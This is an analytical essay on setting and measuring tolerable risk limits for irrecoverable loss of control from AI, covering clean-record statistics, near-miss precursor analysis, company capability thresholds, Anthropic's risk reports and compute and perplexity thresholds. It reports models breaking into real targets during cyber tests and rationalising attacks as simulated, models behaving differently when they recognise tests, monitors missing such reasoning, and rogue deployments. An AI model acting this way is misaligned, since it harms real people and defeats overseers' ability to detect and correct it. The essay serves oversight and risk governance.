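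The clean record also barely helps distinguish a safe industry from a dangerous one. At a true rate of 1% per developer-year, 40 clean developer-years would still occur 67% of the time. At 1 in 100,000, they would occur almost every time. The clean record is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely at the lower rate, although the two rates differ by a factor of 1,000. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now be about 60% confident in the lower one.

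The choice of unit is awkward for a target of 300,000 clean deployment-years. A company with a million copies running at once would accumulate 300,000 copy-years in less than four months. If it counted models instead, it would need 300,000 models in service for a year each.

The quick answer treats the copies as independent, although they share flaws. Suppose a model would try to escape only if it found unguarded access to a large computing centre. Observing a million copies that never find such access would not show what the model would do with it. Those copies provide no more evidence about that flaw than one copy would, and perhaps less than one copy that found such access and did not try to escape.

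Incomplete detection also weakens the bound. If investigators would notice only a fraction d of the events, the bound becomes 3/(n × d). This matters most for lesser incidents, which are easier to miss than the loss of all control. After its incident, AISI scanned about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. If a scan of that size found nothing, the bound would be about 1 in 13,000 per transcript if the scan could detect every case, and about 1 in 6,700 if it could detect half. Anthropic's first search found three of its four incidents. Some monitoring might do worse. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact, they missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the reasoning described the targets as simulated.

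### Learning from near misses

Nuclear regulators have the same shortage of accidents, so they get more information from near misses. The NRC's accident sequence precursor programme reviews equipment failures and other mishaps at American reactors. Analysts take what went wrong as given, then use a model of the plant to calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, resulting in core damage. Events with a probability of at least one in a million count as precursors.

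Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid while one of its two emergency generators is under repair. If the other generator fails one time in 100, and operators would then be too slow to restore power one time in 20, the storm had a 1 in 2,000 chance of damaging the core.

Adding up the precursors gives a rough estimate of core damage frequency. If 100 reactors had that storm and 20 smaller events at 1 in 100,000 each during one year, the sum would be 7 in 10,000, or 7 in a million per reactor-year. The absence of core damage in the same 100 reactor-years would have shown only that the rate was below 3%. (Analysts can extend the calculation to large early releases by adding the chance that containment fails.)

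An AI version could start from the break-ins. With OpenAI's included, the main disclosures from July to September come to ten: four from Anthropic, three from Google, and one each from AISI, Meta and OpenAI. Imagine ten such incidents every year, and give each one three further steps before it becomes irrecoverable:

| Step | Hypothetical chance |
|---|---|
| The AI system carries on after reaching a real target | 1 in 2 |
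| Nobody stops it before it has copies running outside its developer's control | 1 in 1,000 |
| People never manage to shut those copies down | 1 in 100 |

Multiplying the three chances gives 1 in 200,000 per incident, so ten incidents a year would contribute 1 in 20,000 a year for the whole world. That is 50 times a world limit of one in a million a year.

Developers can estimate the first chance better than nuclear engineers could, because they can replay an incident many times, which is impossible with a reactor. In one of Anthropic's cases, an internal research model stopped its attack once it recognised that its target was real. When Anthropic re-ran the model from earlier points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck.

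The second probability is harder to estimate, but there is some evidence. AISI judged that in several of its cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being vigilant. Investigators could run similar exercises in a sealed environment and count how often reviewers or monitors step in.

The third input, the chance that an incident becomes irrecoverable, is missing. Changing it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 lowers the yearly figure to 1 in 2 million, which would meet the limit of one in a million. If recovery always failed once copies were running elsewhere, the figure would be 1 in 200. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that the whole method does not currently work for loss of control. There are no past catastrophes to learn from and no established way to divide the path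 to one into measurable steps, and tests of whether a model is inclined to act this way are too immature.

Ten incidents are too few to show that the risk is tolerable. People kept or regained control in all ten, which puts the 95% upper bound on the chance of an irrecoverable outcome at 26% per incident. (The approximation 3/n gives 30%, which is slightly too high for so few incidents.) The true chance is surely much lower. But with ten incidents a year, a world limit of one in a million per year would require a chance below 1 in 10 million per incident. Showing this by counting alone would take 30 million incidents from which people recovered.

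It is also uncertain whether these break-ins are precursors to permanent loss of control. A nuclear plant that loses outside power has taken a step along a known path to core damage. Anthropic's models were carrying out the exercise they had been given, sometimes recklessly, and Anthropic found no attempt by them to copy themselves elsewhere. If permanent loss of control came from a system that hid its own aims until it could succeed, there might be no visible incidents beforehand, and a year without precursors would be misleadingly reassuring. Jackson and colleagues describe a general version of this problem. Classical risk assessment assumes that analysts can list in advance the ways a system might fail, which is much easier for a cooling circuit than for a general-purpose AI system.

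Near misses still help analysts update their estimates. Jackson and colleagues suggest networks of linked probabilities, which analysts revise as incidents and test results come in. Ten break-ins in a year would quickly correct an estimate of one per decade, but they would hardly change the estimated chance of recovery, so the overall estimate would stay nearly as uncertain as before.

### A rate that does not hold still

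All these calculations treat the rate as constant. With 100,000 copies running, a developer needs three years to accumulate 300,000 copy-years, and by then it will probably have replaced the model several times. Anthropic's four incidents involved four different models. An old model's copy-years count toward a new model's record only if the new model is no more dangerous under the conditions in which people will use it.

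Newer models sometimes behave better. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the hazard could also rise as models become more capable. Suppose each generation lasts six months and is twice as hazardous as the one before. After six generations, the next would be about six times as hazardous as the average of its predecessors, so a bound based on their pooled record would be about six times too low for it.

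The people running the tests also change the rate. Anthropic halted its hacking tests the day it found signs of a problem, and both it and AISI have since tightened their monitoring. Break-ins during tests should become rarer as a result, so the old rate is a poor forecast. The old rate also doesn't apply to ordinary use, where filters are normally on. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, while the safeguards for its coding agents would have blocked two of them.

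A model that can tell when it is being tested causes a more serious difficulty, because it may behave differently elsewhere. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer Claude models did better in replays of the July incident. The reason could be better training, or the newer models could have noticed the evaluation, in which case the improvement might disappear in real use.

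Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests but recognises nine out of ten as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 1,000 are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, so the upper bound on its failure rate in real situations is 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in 10,000. If it recognises every test, the results give no upper bound. Evaluators rarely know what fraction of tests a model recognises, and a more capable model will probably recognise more.

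A model may also behave worse when it believes a situation is simulated, because it may reason that nobody will get hurt. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators to treat attacks in tests as important evidence of misalignment even when the model describes its surroundings as a simulation. In replicas of AISI's test, Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by calling the people it targeted simulated, on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Good behaviour from a model that has recognised the test is weaker evidence, because the model could behave that way in every test and still act differently in use.

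## Counting by capability level: company thresholds and Anthropic's risk reports

If the hazard per deployment-year changes with every generation of models, a limit could be set for each capability level instead of each calendar year. AI developers mostly take this approach, with safety policies that set capability thresholds and call for extra safeguards as models improve. This is reasonable because a system that can't plan an escape needs little safeguarding against one. But although the hazard rate depends on capability, capability doesn't measure exposure, so the limit for each level still needs a unit of exposure.

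### One limit, three levels

Take a developer that may run a 1-in-10-million risk of irrecoverable loss of control per year, a tenth of a world limit of one in a million. It keeps 10,000 copies of a model running all year, and each running copy counts as one system. Dividing the limit by the hazard without safeguards gives the share of failures that the safeguards may let through:

| What the model can do | Hazard per copy-year | Hazard for 10,000 copies | Share safeguards may let through |
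|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 10 million | All |
| Hack, and work alone for days | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Replace a team of AI researchers | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in a million |

These hazards are invented, and the sums treat the copies as independent. At the lowest level, the developer can rely on the model's weakness. At the middle level, it needs barriers, such as restricted internet access and constant monitoring, that together stop 999 failures in 1,000. At the top level, it needs safeguards that fail one time in a million against a system able to study them, and it should not run the system if it can't show that it has them.

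If the developer doubles the number of copies at the top level, the model's ability stays the same but the hazard doubles, so the safeguards must let through no more than 1 failure in 2 million. A threshold based only on ability would not reflect this change.

Giving each level its own allowance would cause a different problem, because the total permitted risk would depend on the number of levels. A developer with models at all three levels could run a total risk of 3 in 10 million. If a regulator split the middle level in two, the permitted total would rise to 4 in 10 million, even if no system had changed.

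The hazard also rises between one threshold and the next. A model 100 times as hazardous as the middle row, but still short of the top one, would need only the middle level's safeguards, and its developer would exceed the limit a hundredfold. Either a level's safeguards must therefore suit the most dangerous model it covers, or its threshold must be well below the point of danger. Anthropic once required such a margin, a sixfold buffer in scaling between the models it tested and the dangerous level. It dropped the requirement in October 2024, explaining that its techniques could not support confident predictions about the buffer.

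### Thresholds without probabilities

Under the European Union's Code of Practice, developers define their own tiers for each systemic risk, including loss of control, based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must describe abilities the model does not yet have, so that developers decide in advance what they will treat as more dangerous. Developers may add risk estimates to their tiers, but the Code sets no maximum probability. Two companies could therefore place the same model in different tiers and both comply.

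The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. Of the categories with thresholds, AI self-improvement is the closest to loss of control. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and Critical if it can fully automate AI research. Self-replication and undermining safeguards are more direct routes to loss of control, but OpenAI listed them only as areas for research.

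Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 comes closer to describing loss of control itself. A model reaches the first level for misalignment when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, DeepMind cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. When a model reaches this level depends on what "rule out" means. If any risk below 1% counts as ruled out, a model would reach the level much later than if the risk had to be below one in a million.

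Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, offered a template for a loss-of-control threshold in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but left the percentages blank. Whoever fills them in must also choose a unit, such as per year or per task. A 0.1% chance of evading oversight per year might be tolerable for a system that could do little harm, but a 0.1% chance per task would mean about one evasion a day from a system that carries out 1,000 tasks daily.

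### How Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic has moved furthest from thresholds towards estimating total risk. Earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* tied capability levels to "AI Safety Levels", each with a list of required controls. They also committed the company to keeping the absolute risk from its models acceptable, whatever other developers did.

Version 3, from February 2026, ended that unilateral commitment. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

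The recommendations still include thresholds, but reaching one now calls for a strong argument that the risk is contained rather than a fixed list of controls. The misalignment threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for acting on their own and deceiving people. It must also be plausible that such a system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The threshold counts access and reliance as well as ability, which improves on thresholds that consider only the model. The same model could cross it while writing Anthropic's training code but stay below it while answering customers' questions.

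The threshold for automated research is harder to apply, and Anthropic admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. If a normal year's progress were equivalent to a ninefold increase in effective computing power, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold increase in a year. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026. Under the July version, a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools only keep progress from slowing down, even if progress would have been much slower without them.

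Anthropic's obligations at this threshold also depend on its competitors. If it clearly leads the industry, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every relevant competitor can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. If a careless rival is close behind, the policy requires neither delay, though Anthropic says it might still pause. A limit on the hazard to the world would be no looser in that last case, and the rival's risk would count toward it, so Anthropic would be allowed less risk of its own.

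### What the risk reports count

The other main change was to publish a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026, the first under the new policy, assesses the company's activities as a whole, including models it runs only internally. The unit of exposure is therefore close to a developer-year, except that the reports come at irregular intervals and none of the ratings is per year.

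This unit avoids some of the loopholes in a per-model limit. A company could not get four allowances by splitting one system into four, or leave out its most dangerous model by not releasing it. The August report covers an internal system called Model 2, which Anthropic does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5, its most capable released model at the time.

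The policy requires less than the February report provided. It covers every publicly deployed model, but an internal model only if its risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in an earlier report. Several internal models could each fall outside that rule and still add up to a significant risk. If a released model had a risk of 1 in 10,000 and nine internal models had 1 in 12,000 each, the sum would be 8.5 in 10,000, and a report on the released model alone would cover less than an eighth of it.

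### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models has risen since October 2025:

| Report | Models assessed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models deployed by summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | All models, with most attention to Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before |
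| August 2026 | Mainly Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

The first rating comes from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial run for the later reports. The rating rests largely on evidence Anthropic had up to 20 August 2025. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 the same rating in a February 2026 report on that model alone, and the April rating appeared in Anthropic's risk update for Mythos Preview. The August report, published on the 14th, covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

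Anthropic's policy updates page describes these reports as quantifying "risk across all our deployed models", but the ratings are verbal. The February summary attaches no probability or period to "very low", and the policy does not define the term. A reader who takes "low" to mean 1 in 100 and one who takes it to mean 1 in 100,000 can both accept the August rating.

The February report's account of sabotage includes one number, which measures severity. Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that could cause a very large increase in the chance of a global catastrophe, for example by 50% or more of its existing level. If the existing chance was 10%, such sabotage would raise it to 15%, and holding the added risk to one in a million would require a chance of sabotage below 1 in 50,000. If the existing chance was 1%, the same 50% would add only half a percentage point, and the limit would be 1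 in 5,000. Turning this relative measure into a limit on the chance of sabotage therefore requires an estimate of the existing chance of catastrophe.

The period a rating covers is also unclear. A model could sabotage safety research this month and contribute to a catastrophe years later. Suppose "low" meant a risk of 1 in 1,000 for the months until the next report. The yearly risk would be 0.2% with a report every six months and 0.4% with one every three months, though the rating would be the same.

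The definition of the event also changed between reports. In February, Anthropic counted "innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations along with the pursuit of dangerous goals. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August assessment excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. A narrower event should be rarer, all else equal, so the increase to "low" may understate how much Anthropic's view of the risk had worsened.

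Axios reports that Anthropic attributed the increase to the year's cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz, the August report's separate claims still supported "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. Lower certainty is a good reason to raise a rating, because the chance that a safety argument is flawed adds to the risk.

### Putting numbers into Anthropic's argument

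Anthropic's August *Risk Report* divides misalignment into kinds and multiplies three quantities for each: the chance that it exists, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Numbers would fit this structure easily, but the report grades its claims about these quantities in words. For example, it rates unknown misalignment that shows up in most situations as "very unlikely" and safeguards as "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe from it.

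Here is one set of hypothetical numbers that fits the words, with irrecoverable loss of control as the harm:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Chance of losing control if nothing stops it | Chance that safeguards fail | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Certain | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Unknown, in most situations | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 2 in 5 | 1 in 25,000 |
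| Unknown, in particular situations | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |

The total is about 1 in 17,000. Anthropic's words would also fit probabilities ten times lower in the first two columns, except where those are certainties, and the total would then be about 1 in 670,000. Taken as yearly figures, both totals exceed the developer's limit of 1 in 10 million, the first by a factor of about 600 and the second by a factor of about 15.

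The factors also depend on one another. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the oversight that would reveal misalignment. It acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Suppose the first claim has a 10% chance of being wrong and that, if it is wrong, there is a 1-in-20 chance of hidden misalignment in most situations and a 90% chance that safeguards fail. The total then rises from 1 in 17,000 to about 1 in 2,000, with the other two rows unchanged.

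Mowshowitz rejects the claim about safeguards for a similar reason. If a model were misaligned in most situations without Anthropic knowing, Anthropic's monitoring would already have missed the misalignment, so the same monitoring is unlikely to prevent the harm. He adds that Anthropic did not notice the break-ins its models carried out during testing until events at OpenAI prompted it to search its records.

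He also doubts that ruling out eight listed routes to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself elsewhere or corrupting the training of its successors, rules out all others. Anthropic had the list when it designed its defences, so a better test would be whether those defences stopped a route that nobody had considered beforehand.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Anthropic promises to report how much risk its systems add to that from other developers, as well as an absolute risk. In the February report, absolute risk means the risk from the whole industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. If ten developers each had a risk of 1 in 10,000, the absolute risk would be about 1 in 1,000.

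This definition prevents Anthropic from treating its rivals as a baseline and reporting almost no risk of its own. But it isn't an estimate of the danger people actually face, because real rivals may be less careful. If the other nine developers each ran a risk of 1 in 1,000, the true total would be about 0.9%, nine times the figure in Anthropic's sense. (The policy also uses "absolute risk" more simply, for the risk that remains after Anthropic's own safeguards.)

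Even if Anthropic concludes that the industry's absolute risk is high, it can continue partly because its own contribution is small. To do so, it must compare its safeguards with competitors', set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument about its small contribution plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

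These rules make the argument visible, but they don't limit how much risk it can be used to justify. Anthropic did not need the argument in February because it considered the risks low and concluded that continuing to develop AI passed "a societal cost-benefit test".

### Outside reviewers

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of these reports. METR (2026) received an unredacted version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and, in March, a revised version from Anthropic. METR also examined the February risk report's separate claim that the risk from automated research was "very low", and did not think Anthropic had adequately supported it. METR kept that verdict in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, citing problems with the overall argument and the interpretation of results.

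The August report fared better. METR had extensive access to private data, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The agreement is weak evidence because "low" was undefined, so the two organisations' estimates could differ by a factor of 1,000. Their disagreement about the threshold is more informative, because careful people with much of the same evidence could not settle which level a model had reached.

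The policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers a model that Anthropic judges to have crossed the automated research threshold and the report also omits information readers need to assess the risk. Anthropic may seek reviews in other cases, and the trust can request them, but whether a review is required still depends on Anthropic's own judgement of a threshold that is difficult to assess.

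Reviewers' access has also varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future, and a regulator relying on such reviews would surely want different terms too.

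METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that such agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge.

That finding is compatible with Anthropic's "very low" rating from the same period, because a small rogue deployment is much less serious than a catastrophe. Small rogue deployments would also suit a surrogate limit better, since investigators can look for them and count them. Four companies over one month make only a third of a developer-year, so a count of zero would have revealed little about their frequency. METR instead looked at ability, alignment and monitoring, which together indicate whether such a deployment could happen but not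 how often.

### Confidence without numbers

MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* criticizes existing frameworks not only for vague wording but also for implying a confidence that nobody has justified. A threshold protects people only if the developer notices when a model crosses it and the required safeguards then work. At the middle level in the first table, safeguards let through 1 failure in 1,000. If the developer's tests miss the crossing one time in ten, the model runs without those safeguards in those cases, and the average hazard is about 1 in 100,000 per year, 100 times the limit. Nearly all of that hazard comes from the missed crossings.

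Safeguards can also be missing after a developer has recognised the danger. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off. Those filters address misuse, not loss of control, but a calculation that assumed they were on would have been wrong throughout that period.

Anthropic has a serious case for relying on judgement. Tests chosen in advance may miss new dangers or raise needless alarms, and its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It has also found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future systems. In February 2026 it conceded that ruling out that a threshold for automated research had been reached required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A precise probability based on such assessments could imply even more confidence than a description of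 the risk in words.

Anthropic acknowledges that this flexibility means one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It would ultimately like third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. Mowshowitz is more worried about the thresholds themselves. If a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find some other way around it. But he also expects companies to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds miss.

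But Anthropic's reasons are arguments against fixed tests and fixed lists of controls, not against a fixed limit. American nuclear regulators set a number for large releases and let operators argue about how to meet it. Anthropic could likewise define "low" as, say, below 1 in 1,000 per year for all its models together, and let its staff choose the evidence. That limit would be far too loose for irrecoverable loss of control, and the risk estimate would still be a judgement. However, METR could then dispute the figure, and readers of the next report could see whether the risk or only the definition had changed.

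## Counting per unit of compute: the legal thresholds and their limits

A developer can count the computation used to train a model, whereas careful people can disagree about whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. The unit is the operation, a single addition or multiplication, and the usual legal thresholds are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. A developer with 50,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach 10²⁶ in 23 days.

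A limit per unit of compute might allow a 1-in-a-million chance of irrecoverable loss of control for every 10²⁶ operations of training. A developer planning a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations would know that its allowance was 3 in a million. A regulator could add up the operations of every developer in the world. Splitting one system into four specialised models would not increase the developer's allowance if the four together used as much compute as the original.

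But under a limit per unit of compute, a developer that trained a model with ten times the compute would be allowed ten times the risk, even though the larger model is probably more dangerous. The total permitted risk would also grow as the industry used more compute. To stay within a world limit of 1 in a million per year, a regulator would have to forecast the year's training compute, much as COSPAR had to forecast the number of spacecraft going to Mars. If the forecast were 10²⁸ operations, each 10²⁶ operations could carry a risk of 1 in 100 million.

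### Numbers that trigger duties

The three best-known legal thresholds are amounts of training compute, not limits of this kind. The European Union's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, uses 10²⁶. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used the same figure.

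| Rule | Threshold in operations | What developers must do above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | Notify the government before development, report on the security of the model and the results of safety tests |

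Both laws call for risk assessment but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, largely leave the methods undefined. In California this is partly deliberate. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that SB 53 lets developers choose suitable practices because they have much of the expertise, and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. Crossing 10²⁶ operations therefore gives a developer duties, but does not settle whether a yearly risk of 1% would be too high.

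New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Such laws do not necessarily cover the events that a frequency target would count as precursors. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's law did not cover the break-in by OpenAI's models.

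### Compute as a first filter

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should use compute only to pick out models for a closer look. More training compute tends to make a model more capable, and a more capable model tends to be more dangerous, so compute indicates risk only indirectly. Risk also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how prepared society is, neither of which depends on training compute. Koessler and colleagues would therefore not let a compute threshold decide whether a risky project may go ahead. They approve of the EU law and the American order because both used compute mainly as a filter.

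A filter works well if the models it picks out carry most of the risk. Suppose 20 models are above the line, each with a hazard of 1 in 100,000 per year, and 500 are below it, each with a hazard of 1 in 10 million. The filter then catches 80% of the total hazard. If developers learn to train ten of the 20 models with less compute, so that they fall below the line, the filter catches only 40%, although the total hazard is the same.

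### Sixfold a year

Developers do keep learning to train models with less compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. A developer could then train six models of the old ability after one year with the operations that one model used to take. A limit of 1 in a million per 10²⁶ operations would still permit the same total risk, but the six models would have to share it. The allowance for a model of the old ability would therefore shrink every year, even if the model was no safer:

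| Years from now | Operations needed for the same ability | Allowance for one such model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 1 in a million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1 in 6 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1 in 36 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1 in 216 million |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10²² | 1 in 7.8 billion |

If a developer's model only just met the limit, an equally hazardous model a year later would exceed it sixfold. Loosening the limit sixfold a year would keep each model's allowance the same, but the permitted total would rise sixfold a year if developers used as many operations as before. A developer would probably rather train one more capable model than six like the old one. That model would get the full 1 in a million, although it could be more than six times as hazardous as the old one. The rate of efficiency improvement is also uncertain, and errors in it compound. If efficiency improved threefold a year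 instead of sixfold, the allowance after five years would be 32 times larger than in the table.

To keep covering models of the same ability, a legal threshold would have to fall as in the middle column, sixfold after one year and 36-fold after two. The legal thresholds are not scheduled to fall. If the sixfold rate had held since October 2023, when Biden signed the order, 10²⁶ operations would now achieve what took about 2.5 × 10²⁸ then.

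Anthropic has since shown how far the thresholds have slipped. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. The count includes the training that follows the initial stage, as backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, relays. Counted one by one, these models would fall below California's line. (Another commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, noted that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more.)

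backslashN worries about international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing centres. If dangerous models need less compute than negotiators assume, somebody could train one at a centre too small to be watched. Nesov's answer is that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require, which may still be a lot.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, makes the opposite complaint. In October 2026 he attacked a draft federal bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for treating every model above 10²⁵ operations as a frontier system (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the threshold at about a hundredth of the compute used for leading models and reports that Sacks expects the costs to fall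 hardest on small developers. He has a point about today's start-ups. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a start-up with 10²⁵ operations could match a model that now takes 10²⁷ in a little over two and a half years. A threshold low enough to remain useful for that long will cover many harmless models at first.

### Training and running

Nuclear regulators count accidents per year of reactor operation, not per unit of material used in construction. Training a model is like building a reactor, and running it is like operating one, so only the compute used to run a model can measure exposure after release.

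Running a popular model can soon use as much compute as training it did. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), and running takes two. A model with 200 billion parameters that took 10²⁶ operations to train would have been trained on about 83 trillion tokens. If its users then processed a trillion tokens a day, after 250 days running it would have used as much compute as training it.

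The compute used to run AI systems has some advantages over the deployment-year as a unit of exposure. Nobody has to decide what counts as one system, an idle copy adds nothing, and a chip that does twice the work in an hour adds twice the exposure. If this compute totaled 10²⁹ operations a year worldwide, a world limit of 1 in a million per year would allow 1 in a billion per 10²⁶ operations.

However, an operation spent explaining a phone bill would count the same as one spent by an agent that can rent its own computers. A company could move a tenth of its compute from chatbots to such agents and greatly increase the danger without changing the total, so a regulator would need a breakdown of compute by use. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that AI companies publish how they allocate their compute, how much AI research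 is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. The proposal is meant to track the pace of development, but similar reports could separate the compute used by agents with wide access from the rest.

Efficiency gains also affect the compute used to run models. If a new version of a model does the same work with a third of the operations, and is just as likely to escape while doing it, its hazard per operation triples. The total risk stays the same, but a model that only just met the limit would now be at three times the limit. The regulator would have to triple the limit to keep permitting the same work, which would permit three times the risk if the developer used the saved operations for more work. Stolen and open-weight models would also run on computers whose owners report nothing.

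The comparison with reactors fails during training. A reactor can't melt down before anyone loads the fuel, but an AI system can act while its developer is still training it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, sometimes with real tools, and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. The model is running during these attempts, but a limit that began at release would leave them out. The developer would therefore have to count them as exposure, even though its accounts list them as training.

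### Limits by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure of the trained model instead of the resources behind it. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Its logarithm is called pretraining loss, after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and to cross each one only after reaching a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

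This would deal with part of the efficiency problem, because a developer that needs only a sixth of the compute to reach a given perplexity would still reach the limit. A METR employee, speaking personally, thought perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase.

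But perplexity reflects only pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so most of the progress came from later stages of training. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 might have stopped very little of that progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes from the same data that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

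It is uncertain how much a limit would slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open models overall. At that rate, an ability that would otherwise arrive in 12 months would take 23 (uncertainty range 16 to 34). Ivanov doubts that the result applies neatly to the leading companies, which would put more effort into the later stages if a limit closed off pretraining.

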